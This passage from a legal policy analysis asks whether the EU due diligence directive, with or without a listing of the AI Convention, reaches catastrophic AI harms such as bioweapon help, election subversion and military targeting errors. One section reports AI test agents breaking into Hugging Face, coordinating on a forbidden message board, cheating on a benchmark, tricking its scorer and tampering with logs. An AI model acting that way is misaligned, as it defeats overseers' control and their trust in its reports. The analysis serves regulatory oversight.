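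Whether OpenAI and Anthropic reach the threshold depends on their sales in the EU. A developer with worldwide revenue of EUR 10 billion would need slightly more than 15% of it to come from the EU, and one with EUR 30 billion would need slightly more than 5%. Both companies have grown so fast, and sell so widely in Europe, that they will probably qualify.

For a company from outside the EU, the test uses turnover in the year before the last financial year, and the company must meet it two years in a row. The duties begin in July 2029, so for a company that uses calendar years, sales in 2026 and 2027 seem to determine whether they apply. The network of national supervisory authorities must publish an indicative list of the non-EU companies covered, which should remove most doubts.

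Mistral AI, a French company, had fewer than 1,000 employees in 2025. Its workforce would have to grow more than fivefold before the directive covered it, however good its models were. The directive sets no minimum number of employees for American developers, so it could apply to Mistral's main American competitors but not to Mistral.

Turnover is also a poor guide to danger. A developer earns nothing from free downloads of its model, so millions of Europeans could use the model without bringing the developer closer to the threshold. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk do not have this gap, because they depend on the model rather than the developer's turnover.

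### Whether developers answer for their customers

Many possible AI catastrophes would begin after a developer has released its model. A company's "chain of activities" includes its distributors but not its customers, such as laboratories that pay for access to a model or criminals who misuse one. A developer would therefore have to consider the harm its customers might cause only if that harm arose from the developer's own operations.

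The directive does not define "own operations", and its wording could be read to include or exclude harm from the use of a company's product. A developer could argue that the legislature deliberately left customers out. Leaving them out would achieve little if every harm from using a product counted as harm from making it. A carmaker, for example, would then have to include drunk driving in its due diligence.

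The opposite argument starts from Article 8, which covers harm "arising from" a company's operations and not only harm that occurs within them. Releasing a model with weak safeguards is something the developer does, and deaths can arise from it. Other provisions point the same way:

- The directive's definition of stakeholders includes people whose rights a company's products and services could directly affect.
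- Companies must consider risk factors linked to their products and services.
- Where relevant, companies must change their "design and distribution practices" to prevent harm.

None of these is conclusive, because they could also apply to harm among suppliers. For example, a phone's design can determine how much cobalt its maker needs from dangerous mines.

The way developers sell AI strengthens the broader reading. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the developer usually generates every answer on computers it owns or rents. The developer can also monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. A carmaker does nothing comparable after selling a car. If a developer publishes a model for download, however, the model runs on other people's machines and the developer loses control of it. Only the decision to publish would then count as the developer's own operation.

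The broader reading therefore seems stronger for models that the developer hosts than for models it lets people download. It would be strange to cover hosted models but not downloadable ones, because nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. Listing the AI Convention would not settle which reading is right, because the annex determines which harms count, not whose activities a company must examine. The Commission's review, due by July 2031, must consider whether to revise the definition of the chain of activities.

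### A model helps someone make a pathogen

Suppose a user persuades a hosted chatbot to explain how to make a virus more infectious, follows its instructions and releases the virus, killing thousands of people.

The first item in the annex is the right to life, which it ties to Article 6 of the covenant on civil and political rights. The item's only example is of security guards who kill someone "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company". The legislature therefore accepted that a company can abuse the right to life by failing to control what someone else does. The comparison is imperfect because guards work for the company and this user does not, but the developer does control the safeguards that failed. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons. This makes it easier to argue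 that the right covers deaths that a third party causes directly.

Two other parts of the annex might apply. The right to health in the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights extends to the control of epidemics. The annex's biodiversity rule refers to the Cartagena Protocol on living modified organisms, which covers engineered viruses. If the virus threatened wildlife, a civil society group could complain to the developer in its own name, which it cannot do about harm to people. Applying the biodiversity rule to a chatbot would be a strained reading, though, and the rule would not help if the virus infected only humans.

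The directive covers potential harm, and a company must take appropriate measures against harm that it has identified or should have identified. An authority could therefore act against a developer with poor safeguards before anyone had used its AI system to make a weapon.

A listing would add almost nothing in this case. The treaty would help mainly in applying the words "should have", because it calls for testing before first use. A developer that had never tested its model's knowledge of biology would find it harder to claim that it could not have known. But developers can hardly claim this now, because the code of practice under the AI Act already covers help with biological weapons and is much more specific than the treaty.

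### AI agents attack an outside company during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to the opening of METR's report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that they were not supposed to have. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July.

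*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used a message board. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

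The incident was not a catastrophe, but agents that escaped in the same way could do far more damage if they reached a hospital network or a power grid. This case is easier than the pathogen case in one respect, because no customer was involved and testing a model is plainly one of the developer's own operations. A covered developer would therefore have to consider this kind of harm.

It is harder to say which right the attack would abuse. Breaking into a company's computers damages its property and business, but neither the annex nor the two UN covenants include a general right to property. The annex would apply if the agents read people's private messages, since item 4 prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy and correspondence. The right to life would apply if an attack could cut off the power to intensive care wards. But if the agents only copied a company's software, the harm would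 probably fall outside the annex.

The treaty would not fill this gap, because it does not protect property either. HUDERIA includes property among its areas of concern, but it cites only regional treaties there, such as a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the annex does not list them.

The treaty would be more useful in showing what careful testing involves. Its research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, and Article 13 calls on governments to enable controlled environments for experiments under official supervision. An authority could cite both when asking whether a developer had isolated its agents properly. Even so, the incident is better evidence of the danger than any article of the treaty. If the directive's duties had applied in August 2026, METR's findings would have given every covered developer of similar agents reason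 to reassess its measures.

If another attack seemed imminent, a supervisory authority could also take interim measures against severe and irreparable harm, such as ordering the developer to suspend the tests. It already has this power regardless of the treaty, but it would need to connect the danger to a right in the annex.

### AI is used to subvert an election

The treaty has most to offer on elections, which none of the annex's 16 numbered rights and prohibitions mentions. The right to vote is in Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the directive covers it only if it passes the further test for rights that the annex does not number.

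Some cases would probably pass, such as a telemarketing company using cloned voices to tell a million voters that polling day had moved. Those who stayed at home would have lost their vote as a direct result. A flood of invented scandals about a candidate is harder to classify, because the voters could still vote and nobody can easily show whose mind the stories changed. Supporters of a broad reading could cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which stated in 1996 that voters should be free from "manipulative interference of any kind". They could also cite item 5 of the annex, which prohibits interference with freedom of thought, though it is unclear how strong the manipulation would have to be.

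Article 5 of the treaty deals directly with democratic institutions and public debate. The Explanatory Report mentions free and fair elections, a plurality of political parties and the independence of judges, and explains that democracy assumes people can form an opinion and influence decisions. If the annex listed the treaty, a court could use this to conclude that mass deception by AI impairs the interest that Article 25 of the covenant protects. A company would also find it harder to say that it had not foreseen the risk.

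HUDERIA is better suited to this case than to the other three because, for democracy and the rule of law, it tells assessors to consider wide and long-lasting effects. That fits the worst outcome, in which a group uses AI to take power and then ensures that no later election can remove it. Such a takeover could be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

A listing would still not address much of the problem. Damage to an institution would not count unless it also abused someone's rights. A company accused of spreading lies would invoke freedom of expression, which Article 5 does not change. Whoever subverts an election is also likely to be a government, a party or a small firm, none of which the directive would normally cover. If they had used an AI developer's model, the directive would reach the developer only on the broader reading of the developer's own operations.

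### A military system causes mass deaths

Suppose an army uses AI to choose targets, and the system mistakes a refugee camp for a military base. Listing the treaty would add nothing in this case, because the treaty excludes matters of national defence.

The present annex goes further than the AI Convention. The directive contains no general exemption for defence companies, and the right to life has no exception for weapons. Using lethal force in line with the laws of war is generally not an arbitrary deprivation of life, but attacking a refugee camp by mistake might be, depending on what precautions the army took. The UN Human Rights Committee's view of Article 6 of the covenant is that nobody should develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. Since the annex ties its first item to that article, a court already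 has better guidance on this subject than the AI Convention could give.

The obstacle is the definition of the chain of activities, which does not cover what the army, as a customer, does with the manufacturer's system. The definition also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of weapons and export-controlled products once a government has authorised their export. A company that supplied the targeting system could therefore argue that its responsibility ended with the sale. That argument would be weaker if people died during the company's own trials, or if its engineers operated the system for the army.

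Suppliers are in a different position from customers. A large arms manufacturer that built another company's model into its drones might have to examine how that company had designed and tested the model. But business partners never have to disclose classified information, which would limit what the manufacturer could learn.

Listing the treaty would probably not make matters worse by importing its defence exclusion into the directive, because the treaty leaves existing human rights intact, including in military matters. A defence company might still argue that the legislature endorsed the exclusion by listing the treaty. The legislature could prevent this argument with a sentence in the preamble of the amending law.

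### Is the addition worth making?

The case against a listing is strong for any catastrophe that kills people. Within the directive's scope, the right to life already covers such deaths, and a listing would not extend that scope to smaller developers or to customers. For the most capable models, the AI Act is more precise, applies to developers of any size and is already in force. The Convention does not mention catastrophic harm, so listing it is unlikely to improve on these rules.

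Supporters could reply that the directive also covers companies that use AI. An electricity company might let AI agents control part of its grid, or a chemicals group might use them to run a plant. Neither has the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk unless it develops such a model, and their due diligence teams may think of labour and pollution long before software. The right to life already requires these companies to consider fatal accidents. But if the annex named a treaty on AI, they would be more likely to ask whether an AI system could cause one, and they would find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. Apart from the arguments about elections, this seems the best argument for a listing.

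A listing might have a similar effect on supervisory authorities. They publish annual reports, decide which companies to investigate and hire staff with particular skills, and a listing would give them a better reason to hire someone who understands AI. But the Commission could achieve much of this without a listing by covering AI in its guidelines on risk factors. It also sets up the network of supervisory authorities and houses the AI Office, so it could arrange for the Office to share its expertise with the authorities.

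Companies might also focus on the wrong risks. Most of the treaty concerns issues such as discrimination, privacy, transparency and complaints, which are important but easier to document than a small chance of disaster. A company could satisfy its supervisor that it had taken the treaty seriously by writing a long report on its chatbot's notices and complaints procedure, without ever testing whether the chatbot would help a terrorist.

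Other amendments to the directive would do more about catastrophic risk than listing the AI Convention, and none of them would require the listing. Legislators could state that a developer's own operations include the foreseeable misuse of its models. They could require an in-depth assessment wherever a company's activities might cause mass death, even if the probability is low. They could also extend the directive to developers of the most capable models, regardless of turnover or staff numbers.
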